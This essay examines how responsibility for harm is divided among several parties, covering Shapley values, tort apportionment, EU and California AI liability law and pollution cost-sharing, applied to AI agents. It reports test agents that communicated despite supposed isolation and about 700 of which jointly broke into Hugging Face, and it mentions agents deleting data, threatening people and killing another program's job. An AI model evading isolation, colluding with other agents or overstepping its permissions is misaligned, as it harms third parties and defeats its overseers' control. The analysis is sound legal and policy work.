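Actual causes and degrees of responsibility seem better for explaining an incident. They identify which actions mattered and how many backups each had, without requiring an exact figure for the harm. But they require a yes-or-no outcome, and the degree can depend on which outcome is chosen. Suppose two carts delay people by 12 minutes and three delay them by 20. With three carts inside, each has a degree of 1/2 for people losing any time, but a degree of 1 for their losing as much as 20 minutes. The Shapley value avoids that choice and gives each cart a third of the 20 minutes.

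Punishment needs something closer to the degree of blame, because the degree of responsibility depends heavily on luck. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 only because Suzy's stone was faster. If each had expected an even chance of hitting first, both would have a degree of blame of 1/4. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and other options, which both matter morally. Friedenberg and Halpern add the cost of acting differently, but not intention. If penalties were proportional to any of these measures, each wrongdoer's penalty would also fall as more joined in. If 100 carts block the corridor, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/99 and a Shapley share of 0.12 minutes.

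In the corridor, the degree has an advantage for training that its inventors don't discuss. Suppose each cart's trip is worth 5 minutes. With three carts inside, the total is 15 − 12 = 3, while one cart alone would give a total of 5. We can penalise each cart by the harm multiplied by its degree and compare that with the other two rules.

| Penalty rule | Penalty for each of three carts | Gain from staying | Penalty for each of two carts | Gain from staying |
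|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Shapley share | 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Harm × degree | 6 | −1 | 12 | −7 |

Only the last rule gives one of three carts an incentive to leave. Once that cart leaves, one of the remaining two also has an incentive to leave, and people can then get through. The rule works here because 12 minutes divided by the two carts that have to leave equals the average value of each departure.

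However, this reward isn't factored. The first cart to leave improves its own reward but lowers the total from 3 to −2. If the other two carts never move, its departure only makes things worse. Two carts that learn at the same time may also both leave. Nobody seems to have trained agents on degrees of responsibility to find out how often these problems occur.

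## How do courts divide damages, and does that fit harm done by AI?

When courts divide compensation among several wrongdoers, one of them may be unable to pay, a problem that the formulas for assigning credit leave out. Courts therefore need one rule for how much the victim can collect from each wrongdoer and another for how the wrongdoers then reimburse one another.

### What each party owes

Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, each owes the victim the whole amount, although the victim can't collect more than the total. Justice Friedman explains in a court opinion on the common-law rule that a wrongdoer may owe everything, however small its share of the fault. A wrongdoer that has paid more than its share can then bring a contribution claim to recover the excess from the others.

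Courts usually set the shares by comparative fault. A judge or jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, including the victim, whose percentage is deducted from the award. The details vary by US state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the main versions in the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The Restatement bases the percentages on how each party behaved, including what it knew and intended, and on how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. It has no formula for combining the two. A jury can therefore give a larger percentage to a cart whose operator knew that the corridor was already occupied, whereas the Shapley value does not depend on what the operator knew.

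Suppose A, B and C cause $120,000 in damages, and a jury puts their fault at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Their shares are $72,000, $36,000 and $12,000, but A is insolvent. The Restatement describes five rules for this situation, which it calls tracks, without choosing one. They lead to quite different payments.

| Rule | B pays | C pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 36 | 12 | 48 |
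| Joint and several liability for financial losses only (here, half of the damages) | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| Joint and several liability only for parties with at least 25% of the fault | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Joint and several liability for everyone | 90 | 30 | 120 |

In the last row, B and C cover A's missing 72 in proportion to their own fault. B adds 54 and C adds 18, so B ends up paying 90 and C 30. The victim could first collect all 120 from C, who would then have to claim 90 from B, perhaps in a second lawsuit. If B has no money either, C pays the full 120 despite having only 10 per cent of the fault.

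The remaining track is joint and several liability with reallocation, which differs from ordinary joint and several liability only if the victim is partly at fault. Suppose A is 60 percent at fault, B 20, C 10 and the victim 10, and A can't pay. Under ordinary joint and several liability, B and C pay 72 and 36, and the victim recovers 108. With reallocation, the victim also bears part of A's share, so B and C pay 60 and 30, and the victim recovers 90. Some states mix the rules. According to a survey by the law firm White and Williams, Connecticut uses several liability in negligence cases, but the court reallocates any share the victim can't collect among the other wrongdoers.

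No version of the Shapley value would help with this choice. Its efficiency axiom makes the shares add up to 120, but doesn't ensure that the victim receives 120. Recalculating without A would also be wrong, because A did take part. The missing 72 must be borne either by the victim, who may have done nothing wrong, or by the other two parties, who were responsible for only part of the wrong. Vandall, in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*, calls this a technical subject with "substantial policy implications", which seems fair because the choice determines who bears 60 per cent of the loss.

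Japan starts from joint and several liability and treats division as the exception. In a 2001 Supreme Court case, a taxi hit a boy, a hospital failed to treat his head injury properly, and he died. The lower court had attributed half the harm to the accident and half to the treatment, and limited the hospital's liability to half. The Supreme Court overturned that limit and held the hospital liable for the whole loss, because both events had led to a single, indivisible death. The Shapley value also assigns half each to two causes that are both necessary. Under the Japanese rule, such shares can affect how the taxi company and the hospital divide the damages between themselves, but they don't reduce what the family can claim from either.

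### Does the division affect how careful people are?

We saw that no way of dividing all the corridor's harm among the carts can make every cart take full account of the harm it adds. Negligence law can avoid this problem. Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Suppose a trip through the corridor is worth 8 to each cart's owner, and two carts together cause a harm of 12. Two trips are worth 16 − 12 = 4 overall and one is worth 8, so it is better for one cart to wait. Under strict liability with equal shares, each owner would pay 6 for a trip worth 8, so both send their carts. Now suppose cart 1 has right of way and courts treat it as careless for cart 2 to enter while cart 1 is inside. Cart 2's owner would owe all 12 if it entered, so cart 2 waits, people get past, and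 no one owes damages.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (a tortfeasor is somebody who commits a civil wrong), analyse both systems formally. If courts set the standard of care correctly and the parties can pay, joint and several liability leads to the right amount of care under negligence but generally not under strict liability. They also analyse what happens when courts set the standard wrongly. That is a serious concern for AI agents, because there is little settled practice on how carefully a company should supervise one. Negligence also leaves victims without compensation when an accident happens despite everyone's reasonable care.

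Insolvency affects incentives as well as payments. A company with assets of only 20 loses no more from a judgment of 120 than from one of 20. Joint and several liability gives its solvent partners a reason to watch what it does, but also makes them pay for conduct they may not be able to control. In a later survey, *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (2000) compare joint and several liability with several liability on deterrence, settlement and fairness, and conclude that neither is better overall. Which one deters better depends on how solvent the defendants are.

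How the liability rule affects settlement and fairness depends on whether the victim's cases against the different defendants tend to succeed or fail together. If two defendants are equally responsible for damages of 120, and the victim has a 50% chance of winning against each, the victim can expect 60 on average under several liability, because each losing defendant owes 60. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full 120 by winning against either defendant. The victim can then expect 90 if the two outcomes are independent, because the chance of winning at least once is 75%, but only 60 if the victim always wins or loses against both together.

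### The Shapley value in tort law

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, treat a court's division of damages as a cooperative game. The value of a group is its potential damage, which is the damage it would have caused without the others. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply this approach to wrongs that follow one another.

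For example, a careless driver causes an injury worth 60, and careless treatment by a doctor then raises the damage to 120. The driver alone would have caused 60. The doctor alone would have caused nothing, because there would have been no patient. If the driver is counted first, the doctor adds 60, and if the doctor is counted first, the driver adds all 120. The Shapley shares are therefore 90 for the driver and 30 for the doctor. In general, if n wrongdoers act in sequence and the damage dₖ requires the first k of them, wrongdoer i's share is

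φᵢ = dᵢ/i + dᵢ₊₁/(i + 1) + … + dₙ/n

So each wrongdoer shares in the damage that it and later wrongdoers added, and pays nothing towards damage that was already there.

The Restatement recommends a similar procedure in two steps. The court first separates the damage by cause, which leaves the driver alone responsible for the first 60. It then divides the other 60, which would not have happened without both of them, by fault. If the doctor was twice as much at fault as the driver, the doctor pays 40 of this second part and the driver pays 20, which brings the driver's total to 80. A weighted Shapley value, with a weight of 1 for the driver and 2 for the doctor, gives the same result. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* claims to rationalise the two-step process in this sense.

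Dehez and Ferey call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, which in this model means that no group pays more than the damage it could have prevented by not acting. The doctor can then owe anything from 0 to 60, and the driver owes the rest. Dehez and Ferey show that weighted Shapley values give acceptable judgments and that every acceptable judgment is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights.

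That second result makes the model a weak test of what courts do. If a judge orders the driver to pay 75 and the doctor 45, we can work out that the weights must have been 1 and 3. Almost any sensible-looking judgment in this case would fit some set of weights. Dehez and Ferey describe their analysis as normative, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that courts don't always follow clear and consistent principles. Judges also make decisions that the coalition values can't reflect. If the treatment was bizarre enough, a court might decide that the driver isn't responsible for the second 60, although the driver's carelessness was just as necessary to that harm.

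The idea of an acceptable judgment also fails in the three-cart corridor. No cart could have prevented the harm alone, so charging any of them is open to objection, and no division of the 12 is acceptable. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez still use the Shapley value for such cases, giving each cart a share of 4 here. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) also supports the Shapley value, finding that it leads injurers who act at the same time to take the right precautions. The paper finds the same for a test of whether each injurer's conduct was a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions. These results can hold even though Shapley penalties failed for the carts, because careful parties pay nothing under a negligence rule.

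The Shapley value seems most useful to courts for contribution claims, when the victim has already been paid and the law gives only a vague standard for dividing the damages among those liable. EU competition law, for instance, makes the members of a price-fixing cartel jointly and severally liable to their victims and divides the cost among them by "relative responsibility". *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* argues that this should mean the Shapley value. One of its reasons is the additivity axiom, which requires that the firms' shares not depend on whether a court handles several losses together or one at a time.

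### The law on AI in December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them (Article 12). National law then governs how the companies divide the cost.

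Article 13 covers cases where an AI acts and a person responds. Suppose defective diagnostic software recommends the wrong drug, a doctor approves it, and the patient is injured. The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Whether the software's causal share is 0.5 or 0.9 therefore makes no difference to the patient, although it might matter a great deal to the manufacturer if it later seeks a contribution from the hospital. The patient's own fault, however, can reduce the award.

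The directive also makes gaps in the record less useful to the manufacturer. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption. This is almost the opposite of Blackstone consistency, which gives every agent the lowest share that fits an incomplete record.

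But the directive covers far fewer harms than researchers would call side effects. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only natural persons can claim. A twelve-minute delay behind a blocked corridor wouldn't count by itself. Nor would the loss of the only copy of the employee's colleague's work, since the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. She would have to rely on national law. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In an interview with Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that supply and use an AI system.

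The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office announced the law in October 2025 (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of anyone winning with this defence, but its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), describes an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

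If A in the earlier example were an AI system, it would always be insolvent, because an AI has no money. If a jury could assign it 60 per cent of the fault, the victim would again recover 48 out of 120 under several liability. California's law rules this out, but defendants can still blame one another. Two business groups had objected that an earlier version of the bill might exclude evidence about other parties' fault. The final text explicitly allows that evidence, as well as evidence about causation and foreseeability.

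At the federal level there are only proposals. In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which includes safety requirements, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states adopt stronger protections (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, the people we have been calling bystanders, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties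 to sue AI developers.

### Seven hundred agents and one company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

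Suppose the damage was 120. As with the carts, the agents' difference rewards would total 0 if any one of them could have done all the damage, and −84,000 if the attack needed all 700. OpenAI would owe 120 in compensation either way, because the agents have no money of their own and the company is responsible for all of them.

Shapley shares depend on what counts as a single agent. If a second company's mistake were also necessary for the damage, that company's share would be 60 if we counted OpenAI as one party, but only about 0.17 if we counted OpenAI's 700 necessary agents separately. Courts avoid this problem by assigning percentages to people and companies, so running more copies of an agent doesn't by itself change a company's share.

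Dividing responsibility among the agents can still help engineers find what to repair. It might show whether a few agents started the attack and the other attackers followed, or what the 500 or so agents that stayed out did differently. The investigation would have to account for communication between agents, since removing one agent's messages could have changed what hundreds of others did.

The number of agents involved may also be evidence of what the company could have foreseen. One agent out of 1,200 going wrong could be a rare failure that nobody expected, but when more than half do, the cause is more likely something they shared, such as their training or the test setup. For foreseeability, that number matters much more than any individual agent's share. A table of the agents' actions also wouldn't include the decision to rely on inadequate isolation, because people made it.

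Liability for damage during testing is less settled than liability for a product on sale. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the EU directive because it is a company. A manufacturer can also escape liability under the directive by proving that it didn't put the product on the market or into service, and a developer might use this defence for a model still in testing. In California, if Hugging Face sued, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agents had acted autonomously, but it could still dispute whether the attack was foreseeable. The rule in the draft SAFE AI Act seems a closer fit, since the agents took unintended actions against a third party.

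### When developers, deployers and users are separate

Often, one company develops a model, another deploys it in a product or service, and a customer uses it. Suppose they bear 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the fault, respectively, for damages of 120. If the developer is an insolvent start-up, then under joint and several liability the deployer pays 90 and the customer pays 30, two and a half times the customer's own share of 12.

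According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, could instead make a deployer liable to the same extent as a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek indemnity, meaning repayment of the developer's part. In our example, the deployer would owe 72 + 36 = 108 and the customer 12. The right to repayment would be worth little against an insolvent developer, so deployers would have a reason to check a supplier's finances and insurance as well as its model. Under the EU directive, if no liable party can pay, a member state may compensate the victim from a fund, preferably without using public money.

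Separate companies can also shift their shares of the damages by contract. A large developer might make its customers agree to cover any damages, in which case the court's percentages would no longer determine who pays. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model state law that would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The EU directive, by contrast, lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company if the software is defective. The victim can still claim in full from either company.

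Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect from any of them able to pay without waiting for their shares to be settled. Each one's share would depend on its "actual contribution to the harm", which sounds much closer to a causal measure than to a jury's percentage of fault. In the deleted-folder example, the system's share was 0.5 if we assumed that an absent employee would refuse and 0.9 if we assumed he would respond as usual. A developer and a deployer could accept the same evidence but choose different assumptions, and so still argue over 40 per cent of the damages.

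## What does dividing the cost of pollution teach?

A developer and a deployer can dispute 40 per cent of the damages partly because nobody can measure how much each contributed. Two factories on the same lake can at least weigh what they discharge. Once we know the quantities, we can use Aumann–Shapley pricing to charge for each unit of pollution instead of dividing the harm among polluters, and the number of polluters no longer matters. This method extends the Shapley value from whole parties to quantities that can vary continuously.

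### Charging by the unit

Suppose two factories pollute a lake, one emitting 3 units and the other 1, and the harm is the cube of the total, which is 4³ = 64. The last bit of pollution adds harm at a rate of 3 × 4² = 48 per unit. The first bit adds almost none, because the lake is still clean.

Aumann–Shapley pricing takes the average of these rates. We imagine both factories increasing their emissions together from zero, always in the ratio 3 to 1, until they reach their actual levels. The price of a unit of type i is its marginal cost averaged along that straight path:

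price of i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(tα) dt

Here F is the total cost or harm, α is the list of actual quantities, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the cost rises with quantity i. The fraction t runs from 0 (no emissions) to 1 (actual emissions). For the factories, the rate at t is 3 × (4t)² = 48t², which averages 16, so they pay 48 and 16.

| Rule | Factory emitting 3 | Factory emitting 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
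| Final marginal rate | 144 | 48 | 192 |
| Remove one factory at a time | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 48 | 16 | 64 |

The method was first used to divide telephone bills. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) sought fair rates for charging many small users for telephone service that an organisation bought in bulk. The rates also had to cover the whole bill. With bulk discounts, charging every minute at the marginal rate of the last one recovers too little. Suppose 10,000 minutes cost $1,000, and the cost grows with the square root of the minutes. The last minute adds only 5 cents, so charging everyone 5 cents a minute would recover $500. Averaging the marginal rate over all the minutes, starting from zero, gives 10 cents, which recovers the full $1,000. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone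 bills, and Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) later proposed it for dividing the cost of shipping cargo to several destinations.

In 1982, two papers independently proved that no other method has a certain set of desirable properties. They were Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* and Mirman and Tauman's *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, give a version with five axioms. Two of them, additivity and cost sharing (their name for efficiency), are familiar from the Shapley value. For pollution, the other three would mean:

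- Rescaling: measuring emissions in tonnes instead of kilograms doesn't change what anyone pays.
- Consistency: if two kinds of emissions have the same effect on the harm, they have the same price.
- Positivity: if extra emissions never reduce the harm, no price is negative.

Samet and Tauman also prove that any rule satisfying all the axioms except cost sharing charges a weighted sum of the marginal rates along the path. Equal weights give the Aumann–Shapley price, and putting all the weight on the end of the path gives the final marginal rate. The factories' prices of 16 and 48 therefore come from the same family of rules. They differ in whether we require the payments to add up to 64.

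This requirement weakens the incentive to pollute less, as it did for the carts. One more unit of pollution from the smaller factory would cause 61 in harm but add only 34 to that factory's bill.

The shares of 48 and 16 are also proportional to emissions, as they always are when the harm depends only on the total, so we could have found them by dividing 64 by 4. The integral is more useful when different pollutants interact. Suppose the harm is x²y, with 2 units of pollutant x and 3 of pollutant y, so the total harm is 12. Neither pollutant does any harm alone, so the Shapley value assigns 6 to each. Aumann–Shapley pricing assigns 8 to x and 4 to y, because doubling x quadruples the harm while doubling y only doubles it.

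### One company or three

If the larger factory splits into three firms that emit 1 unit each, all four firms are identical, and the Shapley value assigns 16 to each. The three firms' combined bill rises from 45 to 48, and the other factory's falls from 19 to 16, although emissions have not changed. The Aumann–Shapley bills stay at 48 and 16.

Splitting can also lower an owner's total Shapley share. Suppose two carts, with widths of 3 and 1, are in a corridor. Any combined width of 2 or more blocks it and causes the usual harm of 12. Only the wide cart could have blocked the corridor alone, so its Shapley share is 12 and the narrow cart's is 0. If the wide cart's owner replaces it with three carts of width 1, the four identical carts each get a share of 3, and the owner's total drops to 9.

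Aumann–Shapley pricing gives 9 and 3 both before and after the switch. (The formula needs a smooth cost, so we have to treat the sudden blockage as a very steep slope.) The narrow cart therefore gets a quarter of the harm even in the original case, where it made no difference and couldn't have blocked the corridor by itself. The method in effect lets both carts grow from nothing and treats each unit of width alike. That makes sense for smoke, which can be emitted in any amount, but a cart always enters the corridor whole.

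Charging by the unit is useful for an AI system that runs as many copies, because its share can stay the same however the copies are counted. In the Hugging Face example, counting OpenAI as 700 agents rather than one party reduced a second company's Shapley share from 60 to about 0.17. Now suppose an AI system sends 3,000 of the 4,000 requests reaching a shared server, and the harm is a delay that depends only on the total number of requests. The system's Aumann–Shapley share is three quarters of the harm whether one agent sends all 3,000 requests or 3,000 agents send one each.

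The unit used to divide the cost has to stay the same when a company reorganises its agents. If the unit were "one agent", a company could reduce its share by giving one agent the work of 700. A break-in has no obvious unit. Messages, hours of computing and stolen files can be counted, but none of them measures how much an agent contributed to getting in.

### How much has each country warmed the planet?

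Brazil proposed in 1997 that industrialised countries cut their emissions in proportion to their contributions to global warming. The United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) published the proposal that year in *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate*. Brazil measured a country's contribution by how much its emissions had raised the average global temperature, because greenhouse gases build up over time and a single year's emissions are misleading. Under the scenario it used, developing countries' annual emissions would match those of industrialised countries by 2037, but their contribution to warming would not match until 2162.

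Governments never used the method to set targets. According to UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil*, the Kyoto conference passed the method to the convention's scientific advisers. Experts spent years comparing ways to do the calculation.

Enting, in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, lists three questions that they had to settle: what to measure, which years to count, and what to do when the effect is not proportional to emissions. One answer to the last question is the marginal method:

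Tⱼ = ∫ S(t) · Eⱼ(t) dt

Eⱼ(t) is what country j emitted at time t, and S(t) is how much a small extra emission at that time would have added to the warming we want to divide. S(t) is the final marginal rate again, with a separate value for each date. That rate made the factories pay three times the harm, but for carbon dioxide it gives a total that is too small, because the gas's heating effect grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra tonne adds slightly less than the one before. If the concentration rises from 280 to 420 parts per million, applying the final marginal rate to the whole increase accounts for only 82% of the added heating effect.

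Trudinger and Enting (2005) compared seven methods in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* and preferred two, the marginal method and a "time-sliced" one that handles emissions from different periods separately. The methods' results typically differed by no more than a few per cent. The differences were largest for regions whose emissions had followed an unusual path over time. For contributions to the temperature change in 2000, the choice of method produced a range about a fifth as wide as the range from other choices, such as the climate model and the gases included.

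Those other choices can change the result a great deal. den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2005), in *Analysing countries’ contribution to climate change*, calculated regional contributions to the temperature rise by 2000 with several simple climate models. These are approximate percentages for two of the four regions:

| What the calculation counts | OECD countries | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| All the Kyoto gases, from 1890 | 40 | 24 |
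| All the Kyoto gases, from 1990 | 34 | 32 |
| Only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, from 1890 | 61 | 10 |

Policy choices like these generally affected the results more than scientific choices did. A later study's results were also sensitive to such choices. Ragnhild Skeie, one of its researchers, said that industrialised countries had contributed 68% of the warming if we count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1850 and 2012 (Davies, 2017, *Simple climate change contribution measure 'remains elusive'*). Including methane and nitrous oxide lowers the figure to 54%.

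The study also considered who counts as the emitter. Suppose one country extracts coal, a second burns it to make steel, and a third buys the steel. Each can reasonably argue that it shouldn't be counted. This is much like asking whether an AI system's effects belong to its developer, deployer or user, and a more accurate model of the damage wouldn't help answer either question. *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions* (Skeie, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2017) recommends publishing a range of results under different choices instead of a single set. That would be sensible for AI incidents too, though a court dividing compensation would still have to pick one set.

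### Cleaning a river

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a country emits it, but waste in a river travels only downstream. In 2007, Ni and Wang introduced a simple model for dividing the cost of cleaning a river that passes through several regions. We know the cost of cleaning each region's stretch but not whose waste is in it. Suppose there are three regions, with costs of 6, 6 and 12 from upstream to downstream.

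| Who pays for each stretch | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region it runs through | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| That region and all those upstream, equally | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| That region and all those downstream, equally | 2 | 5 | 17 |

Ni and Wang proposed the first two rules, and later work added the third. The upstream rule makes sense if the waste could have come from anywhere further up, and the downstream rule makes sense if people who benefit from cleaner water should help pay for it.

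All three are Shapley values. They differ because they are calculated from different coalition values, so the axioms don't determine which rule the regions should use. The upstream rule has the same formula as the rule for wrongdoers who act in sequence, such as the careless driver and the doctor.

The cleaning costs give some evidence of where the waste came from. *Sharing the costs of cleaning a river* uses them to limit each region's responsibility when nobody knows what fraction of the waste flows on to the next region. Suppose, for simplicity, that this fraction is the same everywhere and that cleaning costs are proportional to the waste that stays behind. The upstream waste that settles in region 3 is then a fraction of what settled in region 2, so it can account for at most 6 of region 3's cost of 12. The upstream rule makes regions 1 and 2 pay 8 of that 12, which is more than their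 waste could have caused.

An investigator might be able to do something similar with AI agents that pass work along a chain, if errors spread at a roughly constant rate. The corridor with the unseen worker had no comparable constraint, so the shares could be anything from 0 to 12.

### From a company's oil to a dollar figure

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate how much economic damage major fossil-fuel companies have caused through extreme heat. Their method is a difference reward on a very large scale, and has three steps:

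1. A simple climate model simulates global temperatures with and without one company's carbon dioxide and methane, including emissions from burning the fuel it sold.
2. A statistical relationship turns the difference into a change in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. A damage function, based on past temperatures and economic growth, turns that change into lost income.

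They ran the climate model 1,001 times with different settings and the final damage calculation 10,000 times, to allow for uncertainty at every step. Warming in 2020 was a little over 1 °C, and Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025 °C of it. The extreme heat that Chevron caused between 1991 and 2020 led to an estimated loss of $1.98 trillion (90% range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). For all 111 companies together, the estimated loss is $28 trillion ($12 trillion to $49 trillion).

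Removing one factory at a time gave shares that added up to 100, although the total harm was 64. In Callahan and Mankin's figures, by contrast, removing all the investor-owned companies accounts for about $14 trillion and removing all the state-owned ones accounts for another $14 trillion, which matches the $28 trillion total. The figures add up because the damage is nearly proportional to emissions over the range they study, at about $834 billion for each percentage point of global emissions since 1850. When damage is this close to proportional, the choice between difference rewards, Shapley shares and Aumann–Shapley prices hardly matters.

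The start date matters much more. These are the losses from a company or country that contributed 5% of global emissions:

| Emissions count from | Loss, in trillions of dollars | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 4.2 | 1.7 to 7.5 |
| 1977 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 5.8 |
| 1990 | 2.5 | 1.05 to 4.47 |

ExxonMobil first successfully projected global warming in 1977, and scientists reached a consensus on it around 1990. These later dates therefore reflect what emitters knew or should have known, while 1850 reflects only physical causation. Chockler and Halpern draw a similar distinction between responsibility and blame.

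The counterfactual is also limited. Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions and hold everything else fixed, including the oil trade. They leave open whether the company never produced the fuel or found a way to capture the emissions. If Chevron had left its oil in the ground, other companies would probably have sold more. If they had replaced 60% of it, for example, Chevron's $1.98 trillion would fall to about $0.8 trillion. The same issue arose with the ten people who each recreated GPT-2. Callahan and Mankin also don't subtract the benefits of the fuel, although they acknowledge that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity and that courts may need to weigh this.

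An emitter's share of the losses is harder to estimate for a single event than for a thirty-year total. For the 2012 heatwave in the United States, Chevron's estimated share is $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the estimate is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. So even with decades of climate data, the method can't always establish whether one emitter made one event worse. Most questions about an AI agent's side effects concern single events, and investigators will usually have far less data.

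Callahan and Mankin argue that science is no longer an obstacle to climate liability claims. They leave choices such as the start date to the courts. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* reported in May 2025 that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none had led to liability damages.

### Which AI effects resemble pollution?

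These pollution studies don't discuss AI agents, so applying their methods to AI is an analogy. The methods work because somebody can measure what each party emitted, a tonne of a given gas counts equally whoever emitted it, and there is a model of how the damage grows with total emissions.

Of an AI agent's side effects, electricity use is the closest to these cases. A data centre can meter its power, and an engineer can convert the figure into emissions and apply the same climate calculation used for power stations and oil companies. Dividing a data centre's total among the AI systems that run there is much like dividing Cornell's telephone bill. We would still have to decide whether to attribute the emissions to the power company, the data centre, the developer or the person who asked the question.

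Load on a shared service is also a good fit. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, people send 30, and an AI agent sends 60. We can treat congestion, the average number of requests waiting or in progress, as the harm. In a standard queueing model, it equals load/(capacity − load), which is 90/10 = 9.

| Rule | AI agent's share | People's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final marginal rate | 60 | 30 | 90 |
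| Remove one party at a time | 8.6 | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| Shapley value | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Unlike the climate damage, congestion is far from proportional to load, so the choice of formula makes a large difference. The starting point matters too. Before the agent arrived, the people caused a congestion of only 0.4, but the Aumann–Shapley price assigns them 3 because it is calculated as if everyone's use grew from zero together. If we start the path at the people's existing use instead, we assign them 0.4 and the agent the other 8.6.

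That seems fairer to bystanders, but it favours whoever was there first, just as a start date of 1990 favours countries that industrialised early. A company whose agents had already taken up most of the service could use the same argument against people who arrived later.

The time people spend checking AI output is a less certain case. We can count the reports that agents send to a volunteer who maintains software, and measure how long the volunteer takes to read them. But one agent's report may describe a serious bug while another's is nonsense, so charging the same price for each report would discourage both. We could charge by the minutes wasted, but then somebody would have to judge which minutes were wasted.

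Most of the side effects in earlier sections are even less like pollution. A broken vase, a deleted folder and a threat can't be measured in a common unit, and the harm from each depends on the circumstances. Even when an agent takes something measurable, the amount taken may be a poor measure of the damage. An agent that shuts down another program's training job for an hour has taken one hour of processor time, but the job's owner may lose a month of work if the job hadn't saved its progress.
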